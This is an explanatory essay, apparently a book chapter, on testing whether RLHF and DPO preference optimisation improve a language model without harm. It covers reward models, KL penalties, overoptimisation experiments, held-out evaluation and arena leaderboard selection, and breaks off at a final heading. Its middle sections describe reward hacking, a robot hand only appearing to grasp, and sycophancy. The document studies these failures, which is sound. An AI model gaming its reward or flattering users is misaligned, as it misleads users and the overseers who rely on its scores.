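# How to test whether preference optimisation makes a language model better without making it harmful

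## What preference optimisation does and what has to be shown

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. People read two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler method. Both exist because much of what people want from an assistant, such as tact or a sensible length, is easy to recognise but hard to write as a rule.

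A language model is first trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. After this training alone, it tends to continue a question rather than answer it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which at this stage completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then ran on through executive orders and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped. Lambert divides this further training into imitation of good example answers, preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Developers of leading models now run many rounds of this further training. Preference optimisation deals with qualities that no program can check, so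 its success is hard to establish.

### From a choice to a training signal

Suppose a user asks how to sleep better. One answer gives three plain suggestions, and the other gives a formatted plan for the evening. A rater picks the plan. The record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but no score and no reason for the choice.

Asking people only to compare outputs has practical advantages. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and computer games. In some domains people found it easier to compare clips than to score them, and a typical comparison took three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody had a good formula for scoring. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022),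 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method at OpenAI to the language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, called labellers, ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded up to 36 comparisons.

The recorded choices cannot steer training by themselves, because a model in training keeps producing new answers that nobody has rated. Something has to predict what raters would choose. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r and sets the probability of a choice by the difference between two scores:

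P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

With equal scores the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% with a lead of one point, 88% with two points, and 95% with three. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the probability of a win.

A reward model supplies the scores. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable under its scores, by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the comparisons. A pair contributes a loss of 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so the pairs that the reward model orders wrongly have the most influence on its next adjustment.

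The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score, or a different constant for each prompt, would leave every prediction unchanged. A reward of 7 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration (whether answers it gives an 80% chance of being preferred are preferred 80% of the time) and the behaviour that results from using it. Held-out comparisons, prompts and raters are those used neither in training nor in choosing among the models being tested.

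The Bradley–Terry model also simplifies how people judge answers. It implies that raters stop making mistakes as the gap between two answers' scores widens, but real raters sometimes make mistakes on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater responds at random. A single score also doesn't show how much raters disagree. Two answers may have nearly equal scores because nobody prefers either one, or because raters are split between two strongly held preferences. The labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so this missing information can matter in practice.

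### The RLHF objective

With the reward model in place, RLHF lets the language model answer a large set of prompts, scores the answers, and shifts the model towards those that score well. The objective is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. The expected reward, E[r(x, y)], is the average score of the answers that the model in training gives. The KL divergence measures how far its distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting model. To compute it, we sample answers from the model in training, divide the probability that this model gives each answer by the probability that the starting model gave it, and average the logarithm of the ratio. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the model gives more probability to answers that were rare under the starting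 model. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

A simple example shows the effect of β. There are two possible answers, the starting model gives each half the time, and the reward model scores one a point higher than the other. The best solution multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. The better-scoring answer then appears 56% of the time when β is 4, 73% when β is 1, and 98% when β is 0.25.

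*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model learned from answers close to those of the starting model, so its scores are less reliable for answers further from them. Second, without a penalty the model may end up giving the same high-scoring answer over and over. The penalty also restrains overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

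KL divergence only measures how far the model has moved, though, and a small change can still be a bad one. Because it is an average over prompts, a model could change its answers to a rare and dangerous kind of request with hardly any effect on the average. A stronger penalty does not reliably protect skills either. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to recover losses on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuAD, the reward fell significantly and the test scores did not fully recover.

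DPO pursues a similar goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the solution just described, which gives the best probabilities for a given reward, and rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the probabilities. The reward of an answer then equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its starting probability, plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share the prompt, so this quantity cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving only terms that depend on the language model and its starting version. Training can therefore run directly on the recorded comparisons, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint remains implicit because the formula includes the starting model. DPO thus still has an implicit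 training score, and a rise in that score is no better proof of improvement than a rise in a reward model's score.

### Four meanings of "better"

A developer who reports that preference optimisation made a model better may mean that it gets a higher reward, that raters prefer it, that it is better for its users, or that it is better for everyone else. These often change together, which makes them easy to confuse.

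The proxy reward is the score that training raises, used as a stand-in for what people would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues found in a cross-check that reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Lambert argues in *Over Optimization* that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs in use. Some of the error may come from the instructions given to labellers. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model may have learned to favour hedging.

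Fresh raters, who are outside the training process, see answers from the old and new models side by side and choose the one they prefer. Their preference is much better evidence than the reward, because they never see the reward model's scores and so cannot be swayed by its quirks. But raters are judging a text, and their choice depends on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could properly choose differently on the same pair. The labellers had also not written the prompts, and could only guess what the writers wanted.

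Whether an answer benefits the user depends on what happens afterwards, such as whether the program runs or the advice proves sound. People can like an answer that does them no good. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when truth or their own interest calls for something else, wins approval by its nature. The best-known example is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The paying customer's interests can also differ from the user's. Ouyang and colleagues mention a company that wants its users to stay on its platform for as long as possible, which may not be what the users want.

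The effect on others concerns people outside the conversation. If a user asks for a cruel message about a colleague and the model writes an effective one, the answer satisfies the user but harms the colleague. When prompts explicitly called for toxic text, InstructGPT produced far more of it than GPT-3 did, plausibly because it was better at following instructions, which labellers liked. Such harm is also hard to judge from the answer alone. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers to mark whether outputs were potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how the text would be used. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected group.

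### The claim under test

Call the model now in use the incumbent, and the newly trained model that might replace it the candidate. The claim that deserves testing has two parts joined by "and". Held-out raters, on held-out prompts, prefer the candidate's answers to the incumbent's more than half the time, and no metric of safety, honesty or capability falls by more than its margin. In symbols, with every metric arranged so that higher is better:

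W > 1/2, and C_j ≥ I_j − d_j for every guardrail metric j

W is the candidate's win rate, with ties counting as half a win. C_j and I_j are the candidate's and incumbent's results on metric j. A guardrail metric need not improve, but it must not fall by more than a set amount, called its non-inferiority margin, d_j. The developer has to set this margin before seeing any results, since almost any drop can look tolerable once the release of a popular model depends on accepting it. W, C_j and I_j are true values, which a developer can only estimate from samples. Non-inferiority tests account for that uncertainty.

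The claim includes a condition on fresh preference but none on the proxy reward. The guardrail metrics cover benefit to the user and the effect on others, as far as anyone has found ways to measure them.

The incumbent is not always the starting model of the training run. A candidate may have a newer starting model or extra training in mathematics, and comparing it with the incumbent then measures the combined effect of all the changes. That is the right comparison for deciding on a release. To learn what preference optimisation contributed, the developer also has to compare the candidate with the same model from just before that stage.

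The full set of results forms an evaluation vector: a fixed list of metrics, reported side by side, each with its own pass condition. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, argue for a similar separation. They want capability, robustness of behaviour and openness about governance reported apart from one another, and not merged into a single safety score. Their own audit of ten models is exploratory, but the case against merging needs little data. Arithmetic is enough, as these invented figures show:

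| Metric | Pass condition | Incumbent | Candidate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out preference: win rate against the incumbent (%) | above 50 | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Harmful requests refused (%) | falls by at most 1 | 96 | 91 | −5 |
| Factual questions answered correctly (%) | falls by at most 2 | 80 | 81 | +1 |
| Average | none | 75.3 | 78.0 | +2.7 |

The average rises by 2.7 points, but the claim is false because the candidate complies with nine out of every hundred harmful requests, where the incumbent complied with four. If refusals had three times the weight of the other metrics, the average would fall by 0.4 points instead, but a candidate with the same safety loss and a win rate of 65% would still come out ahead. With heavier weights, it takes a larger gain on the other metrics to offset a safety loss, but a large enough gain still can. Weights heavy enough to prevent this would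 also rule out candidates with small drops that the developer had agreed to accept.

InstructGPT is a real example of this difficulty. Labellers preferred its largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points). On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, a later version of SQuAD and translation from French. If GPT-3 were the incumbent, the verdict would depend on the margins set for reading and translation. The win rate would have been a poor guide to those losses. Ouyang and colleagues included extra training on ordinary text to limit them, and a version without that training did worse on these tests, but labellers liked the two versions about equally well.

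## Why a rising reward score can mislead

The proxy reward nearly always rises during preference optimisation, because the procedure is designed to raise it. The rise shows that the optimisation is running properly, but in several experiments the answers improved for a while and then got worse while the reward kept rising.

### Overfitting and overoptimisation

A model overfits when it does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same kind. To check for this in RLHF, a developer might have the candidate answer a thousand held-out prompts and score the answers with the reward model. If the score rises as much on these as on the training prompts, the candidate has not overfitted to the training prompts.

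Checking the reward score on new prompts does not detect overoptimisation. Suppose raters tended to prefer answers with bulleted lists, and the reward model gives any list an extra half point. Training then makes the language model write more lists, even in reply to a new prompt asking for the time in Tokyo. The reward model adds its half point there too, so the score rises on new prompts even if the answers are no more useful.

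According to Lambert, overfitting shows up as a gap between training and held-out data on the same measure. In overoptimisation, the model does improve on the measure, but the measure no longer matches what users want. A good score from the same reward model on held-out prompts therefore rules out overfitting to the training prompts, but not overoptimisation.

A second reward model makes a stricter check. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one to train the language model and the other only to check it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Even this check can be too lenient. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that Bai and colleagues built both reward models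 on language models with the same pretraining data. Reward models this similar tend to make the same mistakes, and a shared mistake does not show up as a gap between their scores.

### The rise and fall in human ratings

Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart for his work on British monetary policy. The law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

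In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They optimised a series of models against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some were optimised lightly and others heavily. One of the heavily optimised models reached a KL divergence of 250. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were anti-correlated, so a higher score went with a worse summary.

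An ordinary accuracy test may give little warning of this problem. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary, then tested their later reward models on the pairs. The larger model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which other people preferred it. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Such a bias lowers accuracy only slightly on a fixed set of pairs, but it matters much more once the language model is trained to produce answers that score well.

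This is the best evidence that the decline is real, because the judges were people. However, it covers only one task and one early reward model. Tracing the whole curve for many reward models would have required far more human labels than anyone wanted to pay for.

### The gold-reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by using a model instead. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured the gold reward along the way,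 at almost no cost. Most later research on overoptimisation has copied this design.

They optimised with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

Best-of-n has a convenient formula for its KL divergence from the starting model, with log standing for the natural logarithm here and below:

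KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

It comes from ranking all the answers the starting model could give by their proxy score, where u is the share of answers that score lower than the chosen one. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/n. The KL is 1.8 for the best of 16 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and 10 for the best of 60,000.

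The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact KL divergence for models that have a limited number of possible answers, and finds that the exact value levels off as n grows. If a model has ten equally likely answers to a prompt, always giving the best one results in a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. Increasing n cannot raise the divergence above this value, but the formula keeps rising. For short answers, the formula is therefore better treated as an upper limit.

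Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed a simple curve in both cases. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold reward over the starting model:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast the answers improve at first, and b sets how strongly the losses build up. Both constants vary between proxies and between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They note that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

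For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is a − b − b·log d. In an invented example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the slope reaches zero at d = exp(a/b − 1) = 4.48, or a KL of about 20. The table adds a proxy reward that rises linearly with d, because Gao and colleagues saw proxy scores rise roughly linearly once training was well under way.

| KL divergence | Proxy reward (equal to d) | Gold reward |
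|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.01 |

Between a KL of 20 and a KL of 100, the proxy reward more than doubles, while the gold reward loses over half its gain. At a KL of 148, the gold reward is back to its starting value. A developer who sees the proxy reward rise from 4.5 to 7.1 cannot tell from those figures whether the gold reward rose or fell.

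As proxy reward models got larger, b fell smoothly, which allowed more optimisation before the decline and a higher peak. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both.

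Gao and colleagues trained with KL penalties of several strengths and found, to the surprise of many practitioners, that the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. At a given KL divergence, a run with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than a run without one, but no measurable gain in gold reward. In the invented example, a penalty might hold training at a KL of 20, where the gold reward is 1.79, but no penalty would raise it above 1.79. Stopping a run without a penalty at the same KL would give the same gold reward.

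Lambert disagrees, writing that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on training settings. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that tuning the penalty improved the final gold score. This is possible even if the curve doesn't change, because the strength of the penalty determines where on the curve a run ends.

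### Why the gold reward falls

A noisy proxy alone would not produce a fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus random error, both following a bell curve. High-scoring answers are then partly good and partly lucky, and the expected gold reward of an answer is:

gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the true score and the proxy's error have equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is, on average, one point above average on the true score. Optimising the proxy therefore keeps raising the true score, but only half as fast as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, following Manheim and Garrabrant's (2018) classification of Goodhart effects. It can't by itself explain their results, because they saw the gold reward fall.

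They think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, which happens when optimisation pushes answers outside the range where somebody has checked that higher scores go with higher quality. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the reward model's training data, so the reward model gives them higher scores. Training the language model to raise that score then produces answers longer than any in those data, at lengths where adding more doesn't help or does harm.

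A proxy such as length can also fail if it correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Padding an answer then makes it longer but no more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart, and it looks much like random error in an experiment. They use the term adversarial Goodhart for cases where a model deliberately manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this, and warned that the scaling laws may break down for models that can.

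### Direct methods have the same problem

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO can be overoptimised even though it has no separate reward model. They also tested two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use differently shaped loss functions. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven strengths of KL constraint. In place of the gold reward, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

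With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Under loose constraints, performance often peaked after only a quarter of the training data and then declined. The smallest model began to decline almost at once. IPO was less prone to this overoptimisation and showed little or none with the largest model. The law that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

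Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether developers could detect over-optimisation from any training metric. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit scores in predicting people's preferences was almost unrelated to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was no better at predicting the win rate. The win rate still rose and then fell when long answers were penalised, so the models were not over-optimising for length alone.

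*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern in RLHF, DPO and selection among sampled answers. Some newer variants reduce it. In experiments with a gold reward model, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reweighted the training data for DPO and kept the model close to its starting point under weak constraints. This avoided the decline.

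### How much more data helps

If the proxy is at fault, the natural remedy is to train it on more comparisons. Gao and colleagues saw that this helped but found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

gain ∝ √(min(log M, K))

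The argument treats optimisation as picking a winner. Suppose the gold rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Very good answers are rare, so the best of m random answers exceeds the average by only about σ√(2·log m) once m is large. The best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations up, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and carries no information about any others, so nobody can do better with it than to pick the best answer it covers. The KL budget sets its own limit, because a model that may move only a distance K from its starting point can do about as well as someone choosing among e^K random answers. Whichever limit is lower decides:

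gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of answers in the data that would be relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also prove that their method comes close to this limit. It takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair once to rank them all, so 5,000 comparisons are enough to rank about 100 answers. Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the law, though it may take more comparisons to show clearly.

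Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts that users had sent to the model-comparison site LMArena, sampled 600 answers to each from a small language model, and paired the answers into 300,000 comparisons. They trained ten proxies at each of three sizes (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) on different amounts of data, from 600 comparisons to all 300,000. They then tested every proxy on 128 unseen prompts with 8,192 answers each. They used the proxy to choose the best of n answers for many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward across those values.

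They repeated the test in two ways. One used noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the gold model's ranking. The other replaced best-of-n with reweighting, an idealised form of RLHF that weights each answer in the pool in proportion to exp(β × score), so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. The table gives the share of variation (R²) that each formula explained in four of the ten settings.

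| Proxy, labels, method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, clean, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to M or √M, but it is much harder to choose between √(log M) and log M. With clean labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but could not separate the two formulas for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

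Under the proposed law, the benefit of adding comparisons shrinks quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, multiplies the gain by only √(12.6/6.4), or about 1.4. Doubling the gain that 600 comparisons allow would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion. If the gain grew with log M instead, 500 times the data would nearly double it. These ratios come from the formulas alone. The curves that Aouad and colleagues fitted also include a constant term, so 1.4 is not a measured result. On either formula, a developer cannot expect to solve overoptimisation by collecting more labels of the same kind.

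### Limits of the gold-reward evidence

All of these experiments except the one with human labellers used a model in place of people. A gold reward model is a fixed function that another reward model can learn, and the two may share errors because they come from similar language models. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it measures how far a proxy departs from the labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want. They give the example of a robot hand, trained on human feedback by Christiano and colleagues, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold-reward experiment cannot detect when training misleads human raters in this way.

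Aouad and colleagues also trained no language model. Best-of-n and reweighting both choose from answers that the starting model already gives. With 8,192 answers, best-of-n reaches a KL of about 8, whereas the summarisation models had gone as far as 250. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to answers that its starting version would practically never have produced, and the reward model was not trained on those. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that works for one method can't be used to set the limit for the other.

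Aouad and colleagues found the best n for each proxy by using the gold reward on the same prompts they report results for. Their law therefore describes the gain from stopping at exactly the right point. A developer with only the proxy reward does not know where that point is, so the actual gain will usually be smaller.

### Ensembles, pessimism and KL budgets

One response is to use several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose four of five reward models score an answer at 3 and the fifth scores it at −2. The average and the standard deviation are both 2, so a cautious rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the average gives the answer a score of 0. An answer that all five models score at 1.5 keeps its 1.5 and ranks higher. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that such ensembles help in a gold-reward experiment.

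Eisenstein and colleagues tested the idea with human preference data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed and five separate fine-tuning runs from each. The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons. The largest ones for Reddit summaries were right about 71% of the time, with a standard deviation under one percentage point. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time. Their disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, particularly under a weak KL penalty. Accuracy on existing comparisons, which reward model benchmarks also report, did not reveal these differences.

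Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs, but they still failed wherever all the members had the same bias. If all five reward models give a padded answer 3 points, the standard deviation is zero, so the cautious rule, which penalises disagreement, subtracts nothing. With such shared biases, training for factual accuracy made summaries too short, training for quality made them too wordy, and training for helpfulness made assistants' answers formulaic.

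*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure in arithmetic, where the right answers are known and no gold reward model is needed. Several language models judged a model's solutions to school-level word problems, and their combined verdict was the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The same thing had happened with a single judge.

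A related approach, pessimism, lowers the reward wherever it is uncertain, which reduces the gain from producing answers unlike those people have compared. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the reward as uncertain from the outset and draws on robust optimisation, the mathematics of making decisions that hold up when the objective may be wrong. It also explains that the problem is hard because training changes the language model's answers, which changes where the reward model is uncertain. Pessimism depends on a good estimate of that uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues object that the usual estimates cover only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of comparisons, and miss the errors that a reward model inherits from its pretraining.

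Developers can also limit how far the model moves. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks a decline. But nobody knows p, and with 300,000 comparisons the rule gives a budget of about 5.7 if p is one in a thousand and 10.3 if it is one in ten. A budget also restricts good changes, and it does not stop small harmful ones.

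Collecting new labels during training addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model then learns from the answers the language model now gives. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the gold reward. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up, and they had not tested either assumption. More rounds would not reduce the part of the shortfall caused by random error, or correct labels that do not match what people want.

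### Measuring the gap in each case

Lambert calls overoptimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model, but a particular candidate may not suffer from it. IPO with the largest model showed hardly any decline, and many runs stop well before the peak. A model whose reward has risen may have improved a lot, improved a little or got worse.

Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that the Goodhart categories are hypotheses about a case, not diagnoses. Long answers and a high reward are only symptoms, so to call a case extremal Goodhart, an evaluator also needs evidence that the answers have moved beyond the range where the score was reliable.

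In the summarisation project, the reward model gave higher scores to long summaries, and the trained models wrote longer ones. To check how much of their success was due to length, Stiennon and colleagues estimated how often labellers would have preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones at equal length. Adjusting for length lowered the rate by about 5 points, but it was still around 65% for the larger model, so length accounted for only part of the improvement.

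A developer can make the same kind of measurement by saving several versions of the model during training and asking people to compare each with the starting model. If people's preference for the trained versions keeps rising with the reward, the reward is still a useful proxy over that range. If their preference levels off or falls as the reward rises, the reward no longer tracks what people prefer, and comparing answers of equal length or with the same formatting can help to find out why. If the developer then picks the version people liked best, some of its lead will be luck, so an unbiased estimate of how much better it is requires new prompts and new raters.

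## Comparing the models on prompts and raters that training never used

A comparison by new raters on new prompts can answer different questions, depending on which model the developer compares with the candidate.

### Three baselines

Comparing the optimised model with its starting model shows what preference optimisation added. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a study of how to evaluate reward models, reports that the open model Tülu 3 8B averaged 54.1 over nine standard tests after training on example answers and 60.3 after DPO, a gain of about six points.

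For a release decision, the baseline is the model already in use. That model has often had preference optimisation too, so a candidate can easily beat the starting model and still be worse than the one in use.

A third baseline is best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model generates n answers and the reward model picks the best, with no further training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, point out that testing only the trained model cannot show whether a fault comes from the reward model or from the optimisation. If the best of 16 answers beats a single answer from the starting model and the trained model does not, the training procedure is the likely cause. If both do worse than the starting model, the likely cause is the reward model. If the trained model only equals best-of-16, its only advantage is that it generates one answer per prompt instead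 of 16. Best-of-16 stays close to the starting model, with a KL divergence of at most 1.8, so a good result does not show that the reward model is reliable for models that have moved further from the starting model.

All the models need the same prompts, instructions, length limits and sampling settings. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on a few processors, describes a mathematics test that capped answers at 512 tokens (word fragments). The trained model looked broken because the limit cut off its reasoning before it reached an answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, reasoning mode off and stricter rules for reading answers, it scored 90.5% and its baseline 89.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

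### Independence from the training data

The test has to be independent of the training in its prompts, its raters, its judge and, for a broad claim, its subject matter.

A developer should put all of a user's prompts on the same side of the split between training and test data, and also search for near-duplicates. One user often asks the same thing in several ways, so removing only exact copies of the training prompts from the test set is not enough. Even new prompts can favour a model that trained on prompts from the same source. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. On this public site, now called LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from the arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the win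 rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. The higher win rate is therefore poor evidence that the model got better in general, though it would be a real improvement if arena visitors were the model's only users.

Reusing the raters who supplied the training comparisons can also inflate the result. If 20 contractors all like bulleted lists, the candidate learns to write them, and the same contractors then prefer the candidate, though other people may not. The risk was modest for InstructGPT, because its reward models predicted new labellers' choices only about three percentage points less accurately than the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data. The gap could be much larger with a smaller or more uniform group.

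If a language model or a second reward model does the judging, it should come from a different family than the reward model used in training, because models with the same pretraining tend to share mistakes. *RewardBench 2* found that reinforcement learning worked much worse when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, so developers have a reason to keep those two close, but this doesn't limit the choice of judge. If a language model labelled the training comparisons, the judge should also come from a different family than that model, because the answers being judged were optimised to fit its labels.

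The training comparisons should also leave out whole subjects, so that the test can show whether the improvement carries over to them. Results from Wen and colleagues suggest that it often may not. When they used best-of-n, how well a reward model improved mathematics answers had a rank correlation of 0.61 with its accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 with its accuracy on coding prompts.

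### Selective submission to a public arena

Chatbot Arena's voters are strangers who do not know which model they are judging, so it seems to offer most of this independence for free. But Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many private versions there and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

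The highest of several noisy scores is, on average, above that model's true score, even if the models are identical. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the gap. With that much noise, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 21 points too high on average.

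Real submissions differ from one another, which makes selecting the best one more effective. Two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The test with identical models is still persuasive, because any gain from picking the better copy must be luck.

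They recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions. A developer who uses public arena scores as evidence can apply the same principles by naming one candidate in advance or reporting the scores of every version submitted.

### Blind comparisons and the win rate

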